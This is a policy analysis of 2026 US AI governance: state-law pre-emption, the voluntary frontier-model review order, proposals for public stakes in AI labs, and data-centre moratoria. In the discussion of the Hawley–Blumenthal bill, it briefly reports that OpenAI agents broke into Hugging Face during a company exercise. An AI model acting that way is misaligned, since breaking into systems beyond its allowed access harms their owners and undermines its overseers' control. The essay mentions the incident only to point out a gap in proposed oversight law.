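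By the end of November 2026 Congress had still passed no pre-emption law. Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding obligations on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. Trahan then proposed that the federal rules override only less protective state laws. It could be hard to decide which laws are more protective if, say, a state demanded stricter audits than the federal law but less reporting. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the new Democratic majorities could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws.

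### The 2026 order on reviewing advanced models

While it was fighting state safety laws, the Trump administration became worried about the models themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic announced it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit flaws in software. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that such models "spooked some federal officials". Within weeks the White House was considering a government review of new models before release, an idea from the Biden years that Trump's officials had mocked.

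Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the ceremony, then cancelled it. Trump said he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and worried that it would weaken America's lead over China. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, the cancellation reportedly followed calls from technology leaders and from Sacks, who no longer worked in the White House. The draft already disclaimed any power to compel companies, and Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) remarked in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that a few last-minute calls were enough to stop even an order this deferential.

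He signed a weaker version on 2 June, which cut the maximum review from 90 days to 30. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out these steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
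3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

Every step that involves a company is voluntary. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release.

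The administration soon went beyond voluntary measures. On 12 June it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns about them with the Treasury Secretary. Anthropic took both models offline, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners. Officials approved each partner, according to Gao (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

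The White House finished the voluntary framework in August and showed it to the companies but not the public. Gao reports that it exempted open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This is a serious gap, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall copies that other people hold. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition from left and right called on the White House to publish the rules.

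### Did the order change policy?

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order a "marked change" from Trump's largely hands-off approach. The administration did change its view of what government should do. In January 2025 Trump had repealed Biden's order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Seventeen months later he was asking companies for early access to their models. But he had not accepted binding rules, so companies could legally decline. The classified test covers hacking, but not biological weapons or loss of control.

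Companies may have less choice than the order suggests. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. The controls on Anthropic, imposed ten days after the order, support her view. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), saw a "vibe shift" in the administration but said its priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". The company had already quarrelled with the Pentagon over military uses of AI. Executives at frontier companies told one outlet that the administration's improvised oversight was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed.

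They have an interest in saying so, but the criticism has force even for someone who wants strict regulation. A published rule lets a company know what to test and lets outsiders check whether the government applies it equally. Neither is possible with a phone call, which also makes the release of a dangerous model depend on who last spoke to the president.

The policy has become somewhat more orderly since. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of an accord with the frontier labs. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The auditors could look for far more than hacking. But the accord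 is nonbinding, and the government's own checks may be losing independence. PBS News reports that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre to report informally to a White House office.

### What the populist right has won

The populists' clearest achievement is helping to persuade the Senate to remove the ten-year ban. Three months later, Governor Newsom signed California's frontier safety law, which the ban would have stopped the state from enforcing. The populists needed Democratic votes to defeat the ban, and Republican governors probably influenced some senators more than Bannon did, but the Democrats did not have enough votes on their own.

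The populists have achieved much less in new federal law. They can claim only part of the credit for the Take It Down Act of 2025, aimed at sexual deepfakes made without consent, because it passed with wide support in both parties and the backing of Melania Trump. In December 2025 a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, some of which covered chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press. None of these measures addresses catastrophic risk. Hawley's bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal on evaluating advanced AI does, but Congress has not passed it.

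The populists also did not stop the December order against state laws, although its drafters made one concession to them by telling officials preparing a federal pre-emption law to leave state child-safety laws alone. The later turn towards reviewing models owed more to Mythos than to Bannon's podcast, *War Room*. Trump, who has also shown interest in public stakes in AI companies, is evidently willing to depart from the technology right's programme, but he seems to do so in response to security problems that officials bring him rather than Bannon's complaints.

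The two camps have influence in different places. Sacks, from outside the government, was reportedly able to help delay a presidential order, while Bannon worked through one senator's office to help defeat a compromise. The populists lost one of their votes in the House when Greene resigned in January 2026, but their senators could matter more in the new Congress. Democrats will have a Senate majority but not the 60 votes that most bills need, so any AI law they write will need Republican support. Hawley has already shown that he will vote against the technology industry.

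## Should the public own AI companies?

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on evaluating advanced AI mentions "nationalization", a word few Republicans put into legislation. By the summer of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take half of every large AI company. Trump was discussing smaller stakes with the companies, and said that he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Both men want the public to share in the profits, but they disagree about who should make the decisions, which matters far more for safety.

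### Four arrangements with one name

People use "nationalisation" for at least four arrangements. With a passive stake, the public owns some of a company's shares and gets that portion of the dividends and any rise in value, while the existing owners and managers still make the decisions. A stake with votes adds a say at shareholder meetings and usually seats on the board. Under full state ownership, the government gets all the profit, bears all the losses and appoints the managers. Soft nationalisation is state influence over a company through partial stakes, contracts, orders or supervision, without full ownership. It can give officials a great deal of control while private shareholders keep nearly all the money.

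| Arrangement | Who gets the money | Who decides | What changes for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | The public, in proportion to its shares | Existing owners and managers | Little directly, though the government gains a reason to want the company to grow |
| Stake with votes | The public, in proportion to its shares | Public and private owners together | Public directors can block a dangerous decision if it comes to a vote |
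| Full state ownership | The state, which also bears the losses | The state | The state can halt or merge projects, and can also drop safety limits |
| Soft nationalisation | Mostly private shareholders | Officials, case by case | It depends on what the officials of the day want |

The United States has tried all of these outside AI. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (Patterson and Mallaby), a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Rebecca Patterson recalls that the government commandeered whole industries in the Second World War. After the 2008 crash it owned about 92% of the insurer AIG and 60% of General Motors, and sold both stakes within about five years. More recently, the Trump administration took a "golden share" in US Steel, which carries special powers regardless of its value.

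Soft nationalisation of AI has already begun. In June 2026, the government used export controls against two Anthropic models and approved each early user of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, without owning a share in either company.

### The terms of Sanders's bill

Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. An article by law professors Sarah Polcz and Jeremy Bearer-Friend inspired the bill, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Spotlight Remains on Professor Polcz's Proposal for AI Tax*. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows that by August the bill had no co-sponsor and had not moved past the Senate Finance Committee.

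The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would impose a tax that companies must pay in newly created shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that opposes the bill, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The company would create 100 new shares and give them to the Treasury, which would then own half of the 200. A shareholder with ten of the original shares would keep them, but her stake in the company would fall from 10% to 5%.

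Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a company would owe more whenever it issued new shares. If it later sold new shares to investors for $10 billion, it would have to give the Treasury the same number for free, and about $5 billion of value would pass from the existing private shareholders to the public. The same rule covers shares that companies give to employees. Raising money by selling shares would become much more expensive, and for a lab that depends on investors, this could slow development more than anything a public director did. A company that underpaid would owe 60%, enough to give the government outright control.

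The tax applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. This definition is so wide that a maker of warehouse robots could owe half its shares without having trained a frontier model. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) lists Nvidia, Tesla, Waymo and Dell among the companies the tax would reach. The headline is wrong about the payment, which is $1,000 a year.

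Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from AI. An AI company could not belong to a group that did anything else, so Google could no longer fund AI research from its advertising income. The separation would cut off a large source of money for frontier research. The new company would also depend entirely on selling AI, which might make it more impatient to release products.

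### Who would cast the votes

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from names supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from names supplied by the Speaker of the House. Minority-party leaders would submit no names, although no more than four members could come from one party. Members would serve five-year terms, and a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

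The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its representatives on company boards could pursue these goals even if this reduced profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Directors normally have to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders.

The Treasury would get half of every class of share, including the special shares with extra votes through which founders such as Mark Zuckerberg control their companies. With half the votes, it could block a proposal but not pass one alone. In ordinary company law, an evenly divided board could not dismiss a reckless chief executive or order the staff to stop training a model. Managers also don't need a board vote for everything they do, so public directors might learn of a model's release only after the managers had decided on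 it. The board could require such decisions to come before it, but only if the private directors agreed. Sanders says the bill would give the public "the ability to stand up and say no", as quoted in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), which is roughly right for matters that reach a vote.

### Where would $7 trillion come from?

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion "at current valuations". If that is a half share, the companies are worth $14 trillion together. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab*, a hostile opinion article, valued a half share in the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion, which implies a total of about $5 trillion for the companies. The article predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would add to this when they went public at valuations of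 more than $1 trillion each.

The two estimates differ so much because they cover different companies. The frontier labs alone are worth far less than $14 trillion, so Sanders's figure must include the chip designers and the AI businesses of the largest technology companies. Nvidia, whose market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025, could account for more than a third of the total. Much of the money would come from Nvidia, which sells chips to the labs, although Sanders justifies the tax mostly by talking about the labs and their owners.

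The bill authorises Congress to pay out 5% of the fund's value each year, less running costs:

0.05 × $7 trillion = $350 billion a year

$350 billion ÷ 342 million people ≈ $1,020 each

With the Examiner's figure of $2.5 trillion, the payment would be about $365. Either sum would use up the whole payout. The bill also lists health care, education, housing and a healthy environment as uses for the money, so Congress could not send everyone $1,000 and pay for those too.

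A harder problem is where the cash would come from. Sanders told reporters that the fund would keep its shares and pay the public out of company dividends, and he acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. Because companies pay dividends on every share, they would have to pay out $700 billion for an owner of half the shares to receive $350 billion. That is more than total American investment in AI for 2026, which the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts at close to $600 billion.

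The labs are in no position to do that. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for the year, and that xAI lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter. The cheques would probably be far smaller than $1,000 in the early years, unless the commission pressed companies to pay dividends they could not afford.

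Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have put in no money, but if the fund lost half its value, the permitted payout would also halve, leaving less for families who had come to rely on it.

Existing shareholders, including ordinary people with index funds, would bear the cost. According to the Congressional Research Service, eight large technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple, make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Halving the value of their shares would take about a fifth off an index fund, though this estimate is too high because it counts each company entirely as an AI business. On that estimate, a person with $100,000 in such a fund could lose up to $20,000 and get back about $1,000 a year in dividends, while a person with no savings would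 only gain. The poorer half of Americans own about 2.5% of the country's wealth, by Sebastian Mallaby's figures, so most people would probably come out ahead if the dividends were ever paid.

### Trump's partnership and Altman's 5%

Some AI companies, as well as the industry's opponents, have proposed a public stake. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) cites a report that Sam Altman of OpenAI pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a share in the growth of AI. Anthropic has also suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI, and Amodei has written that taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could finance a basic income.

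On 5 June, four days after Sanders previewed his bill in *The New York Times*, Trump told reporters he would meet AI companies to discuss a "partnership" with the public. He said if Americans benefited from AI, "they're going to like it better". Discussions centred on companies handing over shares voluntarily. Officials considered a sovereign wealth fund or adding shares to Trump accounts, which are savings accounts for children, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*.

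The most definite offer came at the start of July, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI might give the government a 5% stake and hoped other labs would do the same. The Next Web (2026) describes this as a donation of shares to a public fund. Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would join, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. The Congressional Research Service found that no details of the White House discussions were public as of July.

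If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, 5% would be worth $50 billion, or about $146 for each American. A fund that paid out 5% of that every year would send each person about $7. That is too little for most people to notice, so the offer makes more sense as politics than as a way to share wealth. In Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win favour with the administration. Mallaby suspects that OpenAI, which is losing money, wants to show investors that the government is on its side. The company may also have feared nationalization. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, said he had been warning other executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". An executive who believed that would have reason to offer 5% voluntarily to avoid being forced to give up 50%.

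The government already holds many stakes of this kind. Patterson cites a Council on Foreign Relations tracker with 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion, in chips, minerals, nuclear energy and other industries. The administration used money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support semiconductor makers, for its stake in Intel. Axios notes that a deal with the AI labs would probably need a new act of Congress. Plaintiffs suing over the Intel stake argue that the government needs Congress's permission to become part-owner of any listed company.

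### What Hawley and Blumenthal's bill says about nationalisation

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model. Anyone who broke these rules would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not threaten to take over the labs, though press accounts can leave that impression.

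One of the programme's eight tasks is to develop options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seems likely to arise. Officials would write proposals, but Congress would have to pass a law before the government could acquire anything. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Even so, the bill would give the government more influence over safety than OpenAI's 5%, because officials could examine a model before its release. MIRI, a research institute that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, welcomed the bill as "an exciting step" in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). But the bill has two gaps. Developers must take part in the tests, but the bill doesn't set a score that a model must reach before release. And the ban on deployment applies only when a system leaves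 the developer's custody, whereas the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face began inside a company exercise.

### What entitles the public to half?

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders argues that AI is built on "our collective intelligence", meaning the books, songs, code and conversations that companies used to train their models, mostly without permission or payment. He compares this shared knowledge to oil, and points to the funds that Norway and Alaska built from their oil revenue. Alaska's fund paid each resident $1,000 in 2025.

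The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, replies that Norway and Alaska already owned or controlled their oil. They did not take half of a private company. Sanders could answer that the public owned its writing too, but this would be a better argument for paying writers than for paying everyone, and a poor one for taking half of a robot maker. Much of the training text also came from people outside the United States, who would get nothing. The claim that everyone contributed to AI supports giving the public some share of the gains, but it doesn't justify setting that share at half or giving it in the form of votes.

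Another argument for public ownership doesn't depend on training data. If AI replaces a great deal of human work, income will move from workers to the owners of machines, and by then those owners may be too powerful to tax. A government could avoid that problem by taking shares early. This argument depends on the forecast of mass job losses being right, but it would apply to chip makers and robot makers as well as AI labs.

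The legal dispute concerns the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which forbids the government to take private property without "just compensation". In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, the law professor Somin (2026) calls seizing half a company's stock an obvious case of confiscation. He argues that taking half of someone's house is still a taking, even though the owner keeps the rest.

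Polcz and Bearer-Friend reply in LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* that governments may collect taxes in things other than money. In 1929 the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore Chesapeake Bay's oyster beds. The Court treated the shells as "ordinary articles of commerce", and Polcz and Bearer-Friend think company shares qualify as well.

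The case supports their argument about the form of payment, but an oyster packer who gave up some shells kept control of his business. Sanders's bill would give the government half of the company and half the votes, overriding the company's charter to do so. A court could well distinguish collecting revenue from acquiring control. A tax without voting rights would be easier to defend, but it would drop the part of the plan Sanders values most for safety.

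If a court sided with Somin, the government could still take the shares by paying for them. At Sanders's valuation, that would cost about $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year. Taking full ownership of the companies would cost twice as much.

### Would public owners be more careful?

Sanders's safety argument begins with the profit motive, which he blames for the race between the labs. Public directors could accept the loss of customers and investors that a long safety test might bring. This is the strongest part of the case for votes, and it distinguishes his bill from Altman's offer. But the payments weaken this argument, because they would give the public a profit motive too. If the fund ever sent everyone $1,000 a year, a pause that halved the companies' value would cost a family of four up to $2,000 a year, and politicians who supported the pause would have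 to explain that loss to voters.

Any money the commission gives up for safety reduces what it can pay out, and the bill doesn't rank the commission's five goals. Reason goes further and argues that the bill defeats itself, because companies that act against their financial interests won't make the money the fund is supposed to distribute. That overstates the problem, since solvency is one of the five goals and a company can be cautious and still profitable.

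A government with even a small stake in a company could become reluctant to restrain it. Axios makes this point about the 5% stake in OpenAI, which would give officials a financial interest in whether to limit the release of a model. But the federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so it already has a reason to want AI companies to prosper, and a 5% stake would add little to that. The greater danger is favouritism, because a stake in OpenAI alone would give the government a reason to prefer it to Anthropic, whereas the tax applies to every company.

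Intel's experience suggests that this danger is real. Mallaby cites a *New York Times* story that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the heads of other technology companies after the government took its stake and asked them to include Intel when they next needed chips. Intel's shares rose by nearly 400%, although chip shares in general rose too. Over the same period, Mallaby says, Intel cut about 15% of its workforce. The government behaved like an investor who wanted a higher share price, and its ownership did not protect the workers. One company is weak evidence, and Intel makes chips, where the government wanted faster growth for security reasons. But the administration describes its interest in AI in much the same terms.

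Public ownership could improve accountability. Sanders's commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and report each year on the positions its representatives took on company boards. A voter could then find out whether the public's representatives had supported a risky release, if the matter came to a vote and the company had no right to keep it confidential. By comparison, the White House has kept its framework for reviewing models secret.

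### Would common ownership end the race?

If one owner held half of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's AI business and the rest, it could in principle tell them to slow down together. None would then lose customers to a less careful rival. For people who think competition makes the labs reckless, this is the best reason to want public ownership.

Sanders's bill bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that "has the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct. If the commission voted at both OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models until they passed the same test, it would affect when each company released its product. That is competitive conduct on any ordinary reading, so a rival or a shareholder could sue.

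The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the prohibition, because the same commission would send representatives with the same instructions to every board. It considers this a defect, since competition normally gives customers better products and lower prices. Someone worried about catastrophe may see such coordination as the purpose of public ownership. Congress could exempt decisions about safety from the prohibition, though it would have to define safety narrowly enough to keep the companies from fixing prices. A law that applied the same test to every developer would have the same effect without public ownership.

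No American owner, public or private, could end the race with other countries. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Chinese government has invested in AI companies for more than a decade, often in return for a say in their decisions, and that Britain started a £500 million fund for AI in 2026. These governments bought stakes to build up their industries. State ownership also draws a lab into the country's rivalry with others, which may make a foreign government less willing to believe that the lab has stopped work on a dangerous system. But a government that controlled its own labs could keep a promise to pause, which would help if there were ever a treaty.

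### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The order that stopped federal agencies from using Anthropic's products arose from a dispute in which the Pentagon demanded to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry. He then labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

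In this case, the government was a customer trying to control Anthropic, and it wanted fewer restrictions. Anthropic could refuse, at some risk to its business, because it was a separate company. If the state had owned it outright, the officials who wanted the restrictions removed would also have been in charge of the people defending them.

The Pentagon had a respectable argument that a supplier should not decide what an elected government's armed forces may do, since voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic. But the argument works well only where Congress has passed laws that fit the technology. Without them, a company's refusal may be the only limit on how the armed forces use AI, and full state ownership would remove that limit.

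We can learn less from the dispute about Sanders's commission, because its members would not answer to the defence secretary and could have supported the two limits as a matter of public safety. Much would depend on whether the members were independent in practice. Trump dismissed members of several agencies in 2025 despite legal protections like the ones in the bill, and a president who could dismiss the commission's members at will would control half the votes in every large AI company.

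Governments also do not always loosen safety limits. The administration punished Anthropic for being too restrictive, then within a few months restricted the company through the June export controls. Officials used their power for whatever seemed urgent to them, and there is little reason to expect them to use shareholder votes differently.

### Sacks's warning and the charge of cronyism

David Sacks attacked the ownership plans a few hours before Trump spoke in favour of a partnership. He blamed AI executives for frightening the public with talk of mass job losses, and joked that he "could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax". But he also objected that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. He wrote that a government in control of AI could rewrite history, watch everyone and make benefits depend on approved behaviour, and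 compared the result to China's social credit system.

Sacks is right that AI would be a more powerful tool for censorship than social media, since it can compose an answer as well as remove a post. But his warning applies more to state control than to a share of the profits, because a passive stake would give officials no new way to change a model's output. The warning also applies to Republicans. Axios attributes part of his concern to what Democrats might do with the stakes, but the administration he served had already told agencies to buy only models that met its definition of neutrality. Supporters of either party might ask whether they would want the other party's appointees to hold the same voting rights.

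Having several independent AI companies protects people, because none can decide alone what everyone sees. A single commission with half the votes in every company would weaken that protection, even if its members meant well. But private ownership does little to protect people if a few companies supply most of their answers.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that the bill was "the most hideous form of crony capitalism". The word "crony" fits Trump's deals better, because a president who negotiates with one company at a time can reward friends. Sanders's tax would apply to every company above a fixed size, and his bill forbids the fund from bailing any of them out. Thierer's charge becomes stronger once the commission starts to vote. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute lists the government's other dealings with companies: "It buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them."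 A company with government directors could ask them for contracts, or for rules that keep out competitors.

The socialist left could also attack the bill. Private investors would keep half of every company, and workers would get one seat in seven on the commission and none of their own on the boards. People who depended on the payments would have a reason to side with the shareholders. If profit makes AI dangerous, half-ownership would leave much of the danger in place. Full public ownership would remove the private investors, but the Pentagon dispute suggests that the state also has dangerous motives.

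### Money and control without shares

Other policies can deliver most of what the ownership plans promise. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance, responded to OpenAI's offer with "JUST. TAX. THEM." A tax on profits or capital gains would raise money from the companies that make money, and it would not require anyone to value a lab or defend seizing its shares. It would raise less if the companies grew in value for years before reporting a profit, which is the situation a tax paid in shares is meant to address.

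The government doesn't need to own AI companies to control them, either. In July 2026 the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to carry out these orders. Such an order could stop a system at once, which an evenly divided board could not do.

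In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) think there are better ways to reach the senator's goals than taking company stock, though they do not rule it out. Elsewhere the two have argued for "public AI", models that public bodies build and run as an alternative to corporate ones. People would then have a service that no company controlled, and the government would learn to build and test such systems itself. However, a public lab that tried to match the best private models would add another competitor to the AI race.

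A seat on the board would give the government early information. Long before any rule about release applies, a director can ask what a company is training and how its staff use unreleased models. Congress could get much of the same information by giving inspectors a right of entry and requiring companies to report on internal use, and inspectors would have no dividend to consider when deciding how to act on it.

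## Should the building of data centres be halted?

A governor's order or a county council's vote can be enough to stop AI companies from building data centres, whereas buying or inspecting the companies would take an act of Congress. By August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause new data centres, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). Most of these moratoriums give officials time to write planning rules. Some supporters hope that a halt would also slow down AI, but whether it would depends on where the computing power goes instead.

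### The federal bill and its conditions

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill that would pause the construction of data centres. Sanders's office described it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", but companies could go on developing AI with the chips they already had.

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers any site of more than 20 megawatts, about a fiftieth of the power of Amazon's site at New Carlisle, if it has liquid cooling or the dense racks that AI chips need. The halt would include upgrades to existing sites. Construction could not "commence or proceed", so builders would have to abandon half-finished sites until the halt ended. For that to happen, Congress would have to pass one or more laws ensuring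 that:

1. the federal government reviews AI products before release and approves only those that are safe, effective and no threat to working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
2. workers benefit from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth with the public;
3. new data centres do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment, get no subsidies, create union jobs, and need the consent of the communities they affect.

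The new law would also have to say expressly that it ended the moratorium.

Only the first condition concerns the safety of AI systems. If Congress passed a testing law, however strict, the halt would continue until it had also dealt with job losses, electricity bills and union wages. But one Congress can't bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

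Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the moratorium bill in June with nine co-sponsors. In her office's announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), she mentioned surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills before "the existential harm AI poses to our society". Neither chamber has passed the bill.

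### New York, Texas and other states

New York was the first state to impose a halt. Its legislature had passed a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul issued her own order on 14 July 2026 instead of signing it. The order stops projects that need more than 50 megawatts, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). At the time, data centres and other large electricity users were seeking grid connections for more than 12 gigawatts in the state. ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) reports that the halt is meant to allow time to write rules that protect the environment and the grid.

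In April, Maine's legislature voted to halt the building of data centres of more than 20 megawatts until November 2027, as the Rockefeller Institute recounts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reports that her only objection was that the bill did not exempt one project that already had approval.

Texas matters far more to the industry, because about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction is there. In November 2025 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, called the state "the epicenter of AI development". Ten months later he told the state's environmental regulator to issue no permits for data centres until companies had audited their demands on the grid and water supply. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, promised to go further and beat him in November. Her terms include union labour, an end to subsidies,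 a ban on secrecy agreements and proof that households won't pay more for electricity or water (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*).

| Halt | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's federal bill (not passed) | AI data centres, including upgrades and unfinished sites | When Congress passes the required laws and expressly ends the halt |
| Maine's bill (vetoed, April 2026) | Sites of more than 20 megawatts | November 2027 |
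| Hochul's order in New York (July 2026) | Projects that need more than 50 megawatts | After up to one year |
| Abbott's order in Texas (September 2026) | State environmental permits | When companies complete grid and water audits |
| Hinojosa's pledge in Texas | Any new permits | When the legislature passes new protections |
| Monterey Park, California (June 2026) | All data centres in the city | Only if voters reverse it |

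Other governors have followed. Tina Kotek of Oregon asked her state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which the trade publication DCD called a de facto moratorium in *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine also called for pauses, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

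### What voters decided in November

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that 77% of voters across all the contests rejected data centres. Ten towns and villages in Ohio changed their charters to restrict large data centres, several with more than 70% of the vote. In June, Monterey Park had approved its permanent ban by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

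These margins somewhat overstate national opposition to data centres. Citizens' petitions put more than half of the November measures on the ballot, and people rarely organise a petition in a town where few residents object. But the results show that where a dispute already exists, the industry almost always loses the vote.

### The change in state legislatures

Until recently most states competed for data centres. Tim Bernard tracks state data-centre bills for the Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026), he compared 308 bills from the few years before summer 2025 with 473 from the 2026 legislatures. The number of bills that created or increased incentives, such as tax breaks, fell from about 98 (32%) to about 54 (11%). Almost 90% of the newer bills tried to tackle or investigate problems that data centres cause.

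The fall in the percentage overstates the retreat from incentives. The first group covers several years and the second roughly one round of legislatures, so lawmakers may have proposed incentives about as often as before while proposing far more restrictions. The measures that became law are better evidence. By the end of July, states had enacted 47 of the newer measures, of which sixteen imposed new regulations and nine cut existing incentives. Only two increased incentives, both in April 2025.

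Bernard also found that fear of AI itself, a common motive among activists, was almost entirely absent from the state bills. Legislators treated data centres as large buildings with high electricity costs. In Congress, by contrast, at least 13 of 43 data-centre bills mentioned AI in their titles.

### Why people want a halt, and why others don't

The most common concerns about data centres are electricity and water. In July 2026 AP-NORC surveyed 3,424 adults, and a majority were extremely or very concerned about data centres' effects on electricity prices or nearby water supplies. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that about six in ten wanted to limit the number of new data centres, including most people in each party.

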